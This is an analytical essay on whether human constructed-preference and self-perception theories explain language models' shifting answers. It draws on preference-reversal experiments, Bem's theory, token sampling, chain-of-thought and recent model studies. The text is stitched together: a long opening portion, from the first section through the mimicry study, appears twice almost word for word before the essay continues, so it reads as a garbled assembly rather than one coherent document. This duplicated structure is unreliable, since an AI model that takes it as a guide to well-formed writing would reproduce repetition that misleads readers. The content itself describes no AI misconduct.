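# Where the constructed-preference analogy breaks down for language models

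## Constructed preferences, self-perception and the comparison with language models

Psychologists who study judgment have found since the late 1960s that people often form a preference when asked about it, rather than reporting one they already hold. Someone asked which of two jobs or medical treatments they would rather have, for example, may put together an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. This is called a constructed preference, and it depends partly on how the question is asked. According to related research on self-perception, people often work out their own attitudes from what they have said and done, much as an observer would.

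Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give answers that shift with the wording of a question, and they write out reasons for their answers. Some researchers now use the psychology of constructed preferences to interpret what models say. In *Aligning to Illusions*, for instance, Wu (2026) asked people and fifteen models to pick the better of two AI-written responses, and called the failings of both a "preference construction problem". Whether this approach is sound depends on how people and models each arrive at their answers.

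### One pair of bets, two orderings

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets like this one:

- Bet P (the safe bet): a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- Bet $ (the long shot): a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, worth $3.94 on average.

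In their first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each such pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Every time they had chosen the safe bet from a pair, 127 students (73%) contradicted themselves by putting a higher price on the long shot. The opposite contradiction was rare, and 83% of the students never committed it.

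These students played for imaginary money. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 14 others individually, with careful instructions, a roulette wheel and real winnings, six always reversed their preferences in the same way and five sometimes did.

The reversal is a problem for theories of rational choice. As *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) explains, these theories assume that a person's ordering of the options should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on which of several equivalent methods is used to elicit it (procedure invariance). Weight satisfies procedure invariance, since two objects come out in the same order on a pan balance, which compares them directly, and on a sliding scale, which measures each alone. Choosing between bets is like using the pan balance and pricing them is like using the sliding scale, but in the reversal the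 two methods give different orders.

Anyone who sticks to both answers can lose money without limit. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter who owns both bets sells the student the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The experimenter has gained $2, owns both bets again, and can start over. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this "money pump" to students who had reversed. Of the eleven they interviewed, six had already changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed one only after hearing this explanation. The other two insisted that both answers were what they really felt.

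Perhaps the students were just careless? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that too. Suppose each student has one true ordering, the same in both tasks. Let p be the probability that it favours the safe bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing, and s the probability of a slip when pricing. Choosing the safe bet while pricing the long shot higher then has the probability

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

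The other three combinations have similar formulas, and together they can be solved for p(1 − p). That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments required values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even at the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, slips should produce as many reversals in one direction as in the other. In the first experiment, the predicted reversals made up 42.5% of responses and the opposite ones 3.1%, so noise cannot fully explain the reversals. The test is relevant to language models because their answers usually include randomness by design.

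The case for construction rests on further evidence about which features of a bet moved which response, because a reversal alone doesn't reveal how people reach either answer. Across 49 pairs in a second experiment, the size of the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's correlated 0.55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher, but only −0.03 with the number who chose the safe bet. Differences in the possible loss correlated 0.82 with choices but had no differential effect on prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that someone setting a price starts from the prize and adjusts downwards, usually too little, while someone choosing has no such natural starting point. Talking about the long shot alone, one participant said that "my assessment of what it was worth to me, you know, changed".

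Slovic's review adds later findings that fit this account. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, as one would expect if dollar prizes have an especially strong influence on the prices people state in dollars. When people produced reversals, they spent a larger share of their time looking at payoffs while pricing than while choosing.

Slovic concludes from results like these that people often construct preferences "on the spot" rather than read them off a master list. He is referring to judgments that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People don't need to construct preferences for routine choices, such as their usual breakfast. Economists who tried to eliminate preference reversals mostly failed, but two teams succeeded in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

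Not every unstable answer is a constructed preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human judgments used to train chatbots, reserves the term for cases where people weigh legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. Other unstable answers come from people who have no underlying preference, or follow surface wording or the order of presentation. These cases are hard to distinguish in practice because they look the same in a single answer.

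### Bem's theory of self-perception

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem offered a new explanation for the result of a well-known experiment. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had asked people to do a tedious peg-turning task and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Afterwards the $1 group rated the task as more enjoyable than the $20 group did. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, arguing that saying something false for so little money is uncomfortable and that people relieve the discomfort by changing their attitude.

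Bem explained the result without assuming that participants felt any discomfort. He had outsiders listen to a tape of a man praising the task, and told some of them that the man had received $1 and others that he had received $20. Those told $1 inferred that he had enjoyed the task more. Their judgments reproduced the pattern in the original experiment, though they had no access to his feelings. The original participants could therefore have inferred their own attitudes in the same way, reasoning that they had called the task fun for almost no money and so had probably enjoyed it.

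According to the theory, people rely on observing themselves only to the extent that their internal cues, such as feelings and settled opinions, are weak or ambiguous. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin demonstrated this in a 1981 paper. They used one questionnaire to remind people of environmentally friendly things they had done, and another to remind people of unfriendly ones. People with poorly defined views on the environment then described themselves in line with whichever acts they had just recalled. The questionnaires had little effect on people with well-defined views.

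Bem's account does not explain everything, either. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper had people write essays against their own opinions and gave them an inactive pill. Those who had felt free to refuse the essay and expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes. Apparently they blamed the pill for their discomfort, which has no role in a theory that people simply infer their attitudes from their behaviour. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and Self-Perception*, proposed that self-perception describes attitude change when behaviour roughly agrees with existing attitudes, and dissonance describes it when behaviour clashes with them.

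Self-perception is the easier of the two theories to apply to a machine. Dissonance requires an unpleasant state, whereas self-perception requires only behaviour to observe and the ability to draw conclusions from it, and a language model can read the text it has already written. But Bem's theory also depends on the strength of internal cues, and it is much less clear what would count as an internal cue in a model, or how to tell a weak cue from a strong one. Without an answer to that, only part of the theory can be applied to models.

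### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, the weights, which training sets and which then stay fixed in ordinary use, however many people talk to the model. The function takes in the context, meaning all the text the model has received or written so far in the current run. It then assigns a score to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

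P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the "temperature", which the operator sets. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top-scoring one. Above zero it samples, meaning that it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. In both cases it then adds the token to the context and runs the function again. Engineers store intermediate results between steps to save time, but these also depend only on the weights and the text.

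Suppose a model's answer distribution in a given context is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". If someone asks the question ten times at a temperature of 1, each time in a fresh context (one that contains nothing from earlier runs), they should expect about seven yeses and three noes. The answers vary because each is sampled from the same distribution, and the model does not change between runs. At a temperature of 0.7, a common default, about 77% of the answers would be "yes".

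Many models now write a chain-of-thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. This text joins the context, so the answer distribution at the end depends on it. If q is the question and c a possible chain-of-thought, the overall chance of an answer is

P(answer | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(answer | q, c),

with the sum running over all the reasoning texts the model might have written. Two runs can part ways early, at a word or two of reasoning, and end with confident and opposite answers.

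Asking for reasoning is therefore also a different way of asking. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, describes two options to a model and asks which implied state of the world it would prefer. It uses two prompts, one that requires a bare "A" or "B" and one that invites the model to take its time and reason before answering. These are two elicitations, meaning two occasions of asking, each with its own wording, format and preceding text. They are formally equivalent in the way that choosing and pricing were for the bets, so procedure invariance would require the same ordering from both.

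### Beliefs and preferences

If a model affirms that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* in one wording and denies it in another, one of its answers is wrong, and anyone can check which by looking at the credits. But when a person picks a safe bet over a long shot and then prices the long shot higher, it isn't clear that either response is mistaken, because there is no similar record of which bet is better.

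Stated belief here means what a model answers when asked whether something is so, as described by its answer distribution. The idea has precedents in philosophy. *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) notes that a model's probabilities concern the next token, not the strength of a belief. It then builds a measure of belief from the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?". But a model can also assent by writing "correct" or "he did", so *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), which uses the Fincher example, considers a version that divides the total probability of all affirmative answers by the total for affirmative and negative answers together. With invented figures, if "yes" has 55%, "correct" 15%, "no" 20%, "incorrect" 5% and irrelevant continuations the remaining 5%, the stated belief is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 74%, compared with 55%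 if only "yes" is counted.

A model's stated belief describes how it answers, which leaves open whether anything inside the model deserves to be called a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets requirements for calling an internal representation a belief, including accuracy and coherence. Coherence requires, among other things, that a model give the same credence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". This is description invariance again, and here hardly anyone would defend violating it. Slovic says that people construct beliefs as well as preferences, but factual beliefs, unlike preferences, can be judged against a standard outside the speaker.

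Decisions also depend on both beliefs and preferences, which an experimenter has to separate. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease. If missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, testing is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease, p, exceeds one third (2p > 1 − p). The same belief can therefore lead the doctor to say both "she is probably healthy" and "test her".

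Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this logic to look for a stable belief behind models' varying answers. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 different requests per case, some for probabilities and some for decisions with stated costs or betting odds. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For highly capable models, this number ranked the held-out answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Weaker models did much worse.

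That is a problem for any simple claim that models make up their beliefs afresh for each prompt. On yes-or-no questions with a true answer, the best models seem to have something fairly steady for the prompts to draw on. Smolin and Wilder also found that this number could shift meaningfully while a model reasoned, so a belief that is steady across prompts is not necessarily complete before the model starts writing. Their result concerns beliefs, and doesn't show that a model's preferences are similarly steady when no fact settles the matter.

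### The analogy as an argument

The comparison between people and models is often left implicit. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. People's answers vary with the elicitation.
2. They vary because people build their answers on the spot, partly from their own behaviour.
3. Models' answers vary in the same way.
4. So models build their answers, and the reasoning that comes before them, in the same way.

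Step 1 is about as well established as anything in psychology. Step 2 is well supported for unfamiliar choices and weak attitudes, but less so elsewhere. Step 3 has a good deal of evidence, since wording and format change models' answers, but how closely the pattern matches the human one varies by effect.

The problem is step 4, which moves from the shared symptom in steps 1 and 3 to a shared cause. Copying is an obvious rival explanation for language models. A model trained to continue human text will tend to reproduce the human inconsistencies in that text, whether or not anything in the model resembles the human process. If both hypotheses predict the symptom about equally well, observing it does little to decide between them.

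Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, provide evidence that copying can be enough to produce a human-looking bias. They told two models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about two imaginary currencies of equal value, and reported that people prefer 12 units of one to 11 of the other. That preference is no evidence that people like one currency more, since 12 units are worth more than 11. The models nevertheless leaned towards the "preferred" currency in their own choices. In another study, the models read abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the paper, the stronger it was in the models' answers, even though the text presented it as a bias. This second result is weaker evidence because the prompt instructed the models to use only the information provided, which encourages copying.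 Both models also date from 2024. Still, the currency result shows that a few sentences about what people chose can produce a human-looking bias.

There is still a case for step 4. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which argues for taking seriously the possibility that language models have minds, cites evidence that models reproduce human cognitive biases and takes this to suggest "at least functionally similar heuristics".

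## Constructed preferences, self-perception and the comparison with language models

Psychologists who study judgment have found since the late 1960s that people often don't have a preference ready to report when someone asks which of two jobs or medical treatments they would rather have. They form one when they hear the question, from whatever it brings to mind. Such a preference is called a constructed preference, and it depends partly on how the question is asked. According to related research on self-perception, people often work out their own attitudes from what they have said and done, much as an observer would.

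Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also give answers that shift with the wording of a question, and they also write out reasons. Some researchers now use the psychology of constructed preferences to interpret those answers. For instance, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people and fifteen models pick the better of two AI-written responses, and called the failings of both a "preference construction problem". Whether the comparison is sound depends on how people and models each arrive at their answers.

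### One pair of bets, two orderings

The classic evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets like this one:

- Bet P (the safe bet): a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1, worth $3.95 on average.
- Bet $ (the long shot): a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2, worth $3.94 on average.

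In their first experiment, 173 students looked at such pairs and chose the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Every time they had chosen the safe bet from a pair, 127 of the students (73%) contradicted themselves by putting a higher price on the long shot. The opposite contradiction, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

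These students played for imaginary money. But when Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 14 others individually, with careful instructions, a roulette wheel and real winnings, six always reversed in the same way and five sometimes did.

The reversal is a problem for theories of rational choice because it violates an assumption that *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) spells out. A person's ordering of the options should not depend on how the options are described (description invariance) or on which of several equivalent methods is used to elicit the ordering (procedure invariance). Weight meets this requirement, since two objects come out in the same order on a pan balance, which compares them directly, and on a sliding scale, which measures each alone. Choosing between bets is like using the pan balance and pricing them is like using the sliding scale, but in the reversal the two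 methods produce different orders.

Anyone who sticks to both answers can lose money without limit. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter who owns both bets sells the student the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys the safe bet back for $4. The experimenter now has both bets and an extra $2, and can start over. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven students whose preferences had reversed in this way. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this "money pump", and two insisted that both answers were what they really felt.

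Perhaps the students were just careless? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that too. Suppose each student has one true ordering, the same in both tasks. Let p be the probability that it favours the safe bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing, and s the probability of a slip when pricing. Choosing the safe bet while pricing the long shot higher then has the probability

p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

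The other three combinations have similar formulas, and together they can be solved for p(1 − p). That product cannot exceed 0.25, but the three experiments required values of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. Even at the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, slips should produce as many reversals in one direction as in the other, yet in the first experiment the predicted reversals made up 42.5% of responses and the opposite ones 3.1%. So noise cannot be the whole explanation. The test is also relevant to language models, whose answers usually include randomness by design.

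A reversal alone doesn't show how people reach either answer, so the case for construction rests on further evidence about which features of a bet affected which response. Across 49 pairs of bets in a second experiment, the size of the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's correlated 0.55 with the number of people who priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all (−0.03) with the number who chose the safe bet. Differences in the possible loss correlated 0.82 with choices but had no differential effect on prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people setting a price start from the prize and adjust downwards, usually too little, while people choosing have no natural starting point. One participant said of the long shot on its own that "my assessment of what it was worth to me, you know, changed".

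Slovic's review reports later findings that fit this account. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners, as expected if people give dollar prizes extra weight when setting prices in dollars. When people produced reversals, they spent a larger share of their time looking at payoffs while pricing than while choosing.

Slovic concludes from results like these that people often build preferences "on the spot" rather than read them off a master list. His conclusion applies to judgments that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, not to routine choices such as what to have for breakfast. Most economists who tried to eliminate preference reversals failed, but two teams succeeded in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

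Not every unstable answer is a constructed preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots, reserves the term for cases where people weigh legitimate considerations differently across contexts. Some people have no underlying preference on the matter, and some answers follow surface wording or the order of presentation. The distinction is hard to apply because a single answer doesn't show which of these produced it.

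### Bem's theory of self-perception

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem offered a new explanation for a well-known experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. Participants did a tedious peg-turning task, then received either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. Afterwards the $1 group rated the task as more enjoyable than the $20 group did. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance. He argued that saying something false for so little money is uncomfortable, and that people relieve the discomfort by changing their attitude.

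Bem explained the result without assuming that participants felt discomfort. He had outsiders listen to a tape of a man praising the task, and told some that the man had been paid $1 and others $20. Those told $1 inferred that he had enjoyed the task more. They had no access to his feelings, yet their judgments reproduced the pattern in the original experiment. The original participants could therefore have inferred their own attitudes in the same way, concluding that they probably enjoyed the task because they had called it fun for almost no money.

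According to self-perception theory, people rely on observing themselves only to the extent that their internal cues, such as feelings and settled opinions, are weak or ambiguous. Shelly Chaiken and Mark Baldwin demonstrated this in 1981, using one questionnaire to remind some people of environmentally friendly things they had done and another to remind others of unfriendly ones. People with poorly defined views on the environment then described themselves in line with whichever acts they had just recalled, while the self-descriptions of people with well-defined views barely changed.

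Bem's account does not cover everything, either. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a placebo and had them write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt free to refuse the essay and expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. A theory in which people infer their attitudes only from their behaviour has no role for that discomfort. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that self-perception describes attitude change when behaviour roughly agrees with what the person already thinks, and dissonance describes it when the two clash.

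Self-perception theory is easier to apply to a machine than dissonance theory. Dissonance requires an unpleasant state, whereas self-perception requires only behaviour to observe and the ability to draw conclusions from it, and a language model can read the text it has already written. But Bem's theory also says that people rely on their behaviour to infer their attitudes when internal cues are weak. It is much less clear what would count as an internal cue in a model, or how to tell a weak cue from a strong one, and without an answer this part of the theory cannot be applied.

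### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, the weights, which training sets and which then stay fixed in ordinary use, however many people talk to the model. The function takes in the context, meaning all the text the model has received or written so far in the current run. It then assigns a score to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

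P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the "temperature", a setting the operator controls. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top-scoring one. Above zero, it samples, which means it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the function again. Engineers store intermediate results between steps to save time, but these too depend only on the weights and the text.

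Suppose that in a given context a model's answer distribution is 70% "yes" and 30% "no". Someone who asks the question ten times at temperature T = 1, with nothing carried over from earlier runs, should expect about seven yeses and three noes. The model does not change between runs. At T = 0.7, a common default, the same model would answer "yes" about 77% of the time.

Many models now write a chain-of-thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. This text joins the context, so the answer distribution at the end depends on it. If q is the question and c a possible chain-of-thought, the overall chance of an answer is

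P(answer | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(answer | q, c),

with the sum running over all the reasoning texts the model might have written. Two runs can part ways early, at a word or two of reasoning, and end with confident and opposite answers.

It also follows that asking a model to reason first is a different way of asking. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses two prompts that each describe two options and ask which implied state of the world the model would prefer. One requires a bare "A" or "B", while the other invites the model to take its time and reason before answering. These are two elicitations, where an elicitation is one occasion of asking, including its wording, format and preceding text. They are formally equivalent, as choosing and pricing were for the bets, so procedure invariance would require the model to order the options the same way under both.

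### Beliefs and preferences

Whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is a matter of fact, and anyone can check a model's answer against the film's credits. If the answer changes from yes to no when the question is reworded, one of the two answers is wrong. There is no comparable record of whether a safe bet is better than a long shot, so when a person picks the safe bet and then prices the long shot higher, it isn't clear that either response is mistaken.

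A model's stated belief is the distribution of its answers when someone asks whether something is so. The idea has precedents in philosophy. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that a model's probabilities are for the next token and not the strength of a belief, but it uses one of them to measure belief, the probability of "yes" after the question "Is it the case that p?". A model can also assent by writing "correct" or "indeed", so *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers a version that adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative answers and divides by the total for affirmative and negative answers. With invented figures, if "yes" has 55%, "correct" 15%, "no" 20%, "incorrect" 5% and irrelevant continuations the remaining 5%, the stated belief is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 74%, compared with 55% if only "yes" is counted.

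A model's stated belief is a fact about its answers, and it leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets requirements for saying that something does, including accuracy and coherence. Coherence requires, among other things, that a model give the same credence to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". This is description invariance again, and hardly anyone would defend violating it here. Slovic says that people construct beliefs as well as preferences, so the psychology applies to both, but a factual belief, unlike a preference, has a standard outside the speaker.

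Decisions also depend on both beliefs and preferences, and an experimenter has to separate the two. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 40% chance of kidney disease. If missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, testing is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease, p, satisfies 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. The same belief can therefore lead the doctor to say "she is probably healthy" and to order the test.

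Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this logic to look for a stable belief behind models' varying answers. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For every case, they gave each model 16 different requests, some for probabilities and some for decisions, including decisions with stated costs or betting odds. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. For highly capable models, this number ranked the held-out answers well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. It did much worse for weaker models.

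That counts against any simple claim that models construct their beliefs afresh for each prompt. On yes-or-no questions with a true answer, the best models seem to have something fairly steady that they draw on across prompts. Smolin and Wilder also found that this number could shift meaningfully while a model reasoned, so steadiness across prompts does not mean that a model's belief is complete before it starts writing. Their result concerns beliefs, and does not show that a model's preferences are similarly steady when no fact settles the matter.

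### The analogy as an argument

Researchers often leave the comparison between people and models implicit. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. People's answers vary with the elicitation.
2. They vary because people build their answers on the spot, partly from their own behaviour.
3. Models' answers vary in the same way.
4. So models build their answers, and the reasoning that comes before them, in the same way.

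Step 1 is among the best-supported claims in psychology. Step 2 is well supported for unfamiliar choices and weak attitudes, but less so elsewhere. Step 3 also has considerable support, since wording and format change models' answers, but how closely these changes match those seen in people varies by effect.

The problem is step 4, which moves from the shared symptom described in steps 1 and 3 to a shared cause. A symptom is evidence for a cause only to the extent that it would be less likely under other possible causes. For language models, an obvious alternative cause is copying. A model that has learned to continue human text will tend to reproduce the inconsistencies in that text, whether or not anything in the model resembles the human process that produced them. If the symptom is about equally likely under both explanations, observing it does little to decide between them.

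Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, provide evidence that copying can be enough to produce a bias. They told two models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, that two imaginary currencies had exactly equal value and that people prefer 12 units of one to 11 of the other. That preference can be explained by the larger amount, so it isn't evidence that people like one currency more. The models still leaned towards the "preferred" currency in their own choices. In another of the studies, the models read abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The degree of loss aversion in the paper predicted the degree in the models' answers, even where the text presented it as a bias. This result is weaker evidence because the prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which encourages copying. Both models also date from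 2024. Still, the currency result shows that a few sentences about what people chose can produce a human-looking bias.

There is still a case for step 4. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which criticises quick dismissals of the idea that language models have minds, cites evidence that models reproduce human cognitive biases and takes it to suggest "at least functionally similar heuristics". That claim is weaker than step 4, and researchers can test it by examining how the choices are produced, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their bets.

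Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, ran such a test on shopping. They began with a theory of how context affects human buyers. In an organic farm shop, someone treats jam as a luxury, cares more about quality and less about price, and so buys the fancy jar. In a convenience store, the same person treats jam as a staple and cares more about price. Sun and colleagues gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium product, with cues that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often after the treat-like cues, on average more than twice as often, so the models resembled human buyers when judged by their choices alone.

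Then the experimenters varied prices and qualities to measure how much each one mattered. They could do this for ten of the models, with five kinds of cue. A treat-like cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of the combinations, close to the 25% expected if each direction were random. Another prediction did better: cues had most effect on products that were neither clearly luxuries nor clearly staples. No people answered the same questions, so the human side of the comparison comes from theory and earlier studies, and a defender of step 4 could blame the theory. But step 4 needs this kind of evidence, and for this kind of choice the evidence weighs against a common cause. *LLMorphism* (2026) warns against inferring similar cognitive architecture from similar language when people come to see themselves as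 language models. The inference is no better when it is used to attribute human psychology to the models.

Four known differences between people and models add to the doubt: memory between questions, random sampling of answers, generated text that serves as working memory, and training on human explanations. The students who priced the bets had chosen among them an hour earlier and could, in principle, remember doing so. A model that is given the two questions in separate contexts has no record of its first answer when it gives the second, so it cannot detect the conflict between them or make the inference from earlier choice to attitude that Bem's theory would require.

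A person's choice presumably reveals something about that person, if only their state at that moment. When a language model's answer is sampled, its choice between two evenly matched options may depend more on the random draw than on the weights. Any reasons the model gives afterwards would then be reasons for a random outcome.

People also do much of their explaining after they have decided, whereas a chain-of-thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the input for it. Even so, the order alone does not show whether the chain-of-thought helped produce the answer or was post-hoc reasoning, written when the answer was already fixed.

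Language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, in which people often explain their choices and psychologists discuss why those explanations are unreliable. A model can therefore give a reason that sounds like a person's, whatever process led to its answer.

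## Do wording and format change models' answers as they change people's?

The comparison between people and models looks strongest in how their answers change with a question's wording and format. But researchers still disagree about what these changes reveal about people, so there is more than one explanation of human answers to compare models against.

### Retrieved, discovered or constructed

Most of economics assumes that people already have a ranking of the options and answer a question by looking it up, perhaps with some error. On that assumption, wording should matter only when it confuses someone.

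The economist Charles Plott argued in the 1990s that people discover preferences they already have. In his account, their first answers to an unfamiliar problem are impulsive, but they learn what they want through practice, feedback and real stakes. This fits the two market experiments in which preference reversals disappeared. The account is harder to apply to a model, whose weights don't change as it answers.

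The third account is Slovic's, that people construct preferences when asked. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson added that people have several strategies for choosing, such as weighing every feature or comparing the options only on the most important one. People pick a strategy based on how much effort the task takes and how accurate they need to be, so a new format can change their strategy and therefore their answer.

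Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, argued in 2008 that the constructed-preference view had gone too far. Shoppers tend to pick the middle of three options, so a shop can sell more medium-firm pillows by displaying them between soft and hard ones. But the display doesn't affect how well the buyer sleeps. Simonson concluded that some preferences are inherent, meaning people have stable dispositions to like certain things, including things they have never tried.

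Whichever account is right, psychologists know a fair amount about why particular questions push people in particular directions. One cause is compatibility with the response scale. People give extra weight to information in the same units as their answer, such as dollar prizes when they are setting a dollar price. Another cause is prominence. People who have to choose between options seem to look for a reason, and they find one in the most important attribute. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one that would reduce annual deaths from 600 to 500 for $55 million and one that would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. Of the people who chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Others saw the problem with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their figures implied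 a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

Both causes let us predict which way an answer will move, so the analogy requires models' answers to move in the predicted direction, not just to move.

### General principles and concrete scenarios

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to models. They wrote 23 general questions, paraphrased each one ten ways, and paired each with several concrete scenarios. A model's deviation is the absolute difference between the share of paraphrases in which it endorses a principle and the share of scenarios in which it follows that principle. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1's deviation was 0.203 for questions about fairness and 0.617 for questions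 about reciprocity. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because 84% of its answers to the general questions were neutral, although it did take sides in the scenarios.

These gaps are large, but it is unclear how much of them is inconsistency. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five. It did not swerve when that meant hitting two people. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation from the utilitarian principle, but the model had only endorsed sacrificing one life for five, which does not commit it to sacrificing two.

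Another general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. In the matching scenarios, the model plays Peter or Kate and picks the candidate it likes. GPT-4.1 picked the better-looking candidate as Peter and the richer one as Kate, even though the candidates' incomes and descriptions stayed the same between versions. This could be a gender stereotype in the model's own choices, or its prediction of what a typical Kate would do. Nottingham, who reviewed several papers of this kind, objected to casting the model as a human character. The objection seems right, because a role gives the model someone else's preferences to express.

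The study is still a good reason not to predict a model's choices from the principles it endorses, but it is weaker evidence about wording because most of the scenarios also changed the facts.

### Questionnaires and games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, measured the same preferences in two settings. They gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) a battery of 15 tests, made up of one-off decisions such as how to divide money with someone else. The models also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. Abels and colleagues fitted one formula to both settings, up to a scaling factor:

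U = θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE

X is the model's own payoff, Y the partner's, and E the effect on the environment. The altruism parameter θₐ is the weight the model gives the partner's payoff, as a share of the weight it gives both payoffs. Without instructions about what to value, all three models had a θₐ of about 0.5 on the tests and close to zero in every game. They also gave the environment much more weight on the tests than in the games.

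One of the games shows how much this matters. Each token a player contributes returns m to that player and n to the partner, where m is less than 1 but m + n is more than 1. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, contributing a token changes the player's utility in proportion to

(1 − θₐ)(m − 1) + θₐn.

With θₐ at 0.5, this equals (m + n − 1)/2, which is always positive, so the player should contribute everything. If θₐ is zero, it equals m − 1, which is always negative, and the player should contribute nothing. The tests and the games therefore imply opposite behaviour for the same model. When Abels and colleagues used the test results to predict the last round of each game, where there are no later rounds to plan for, every model earned more for itself than predicted.

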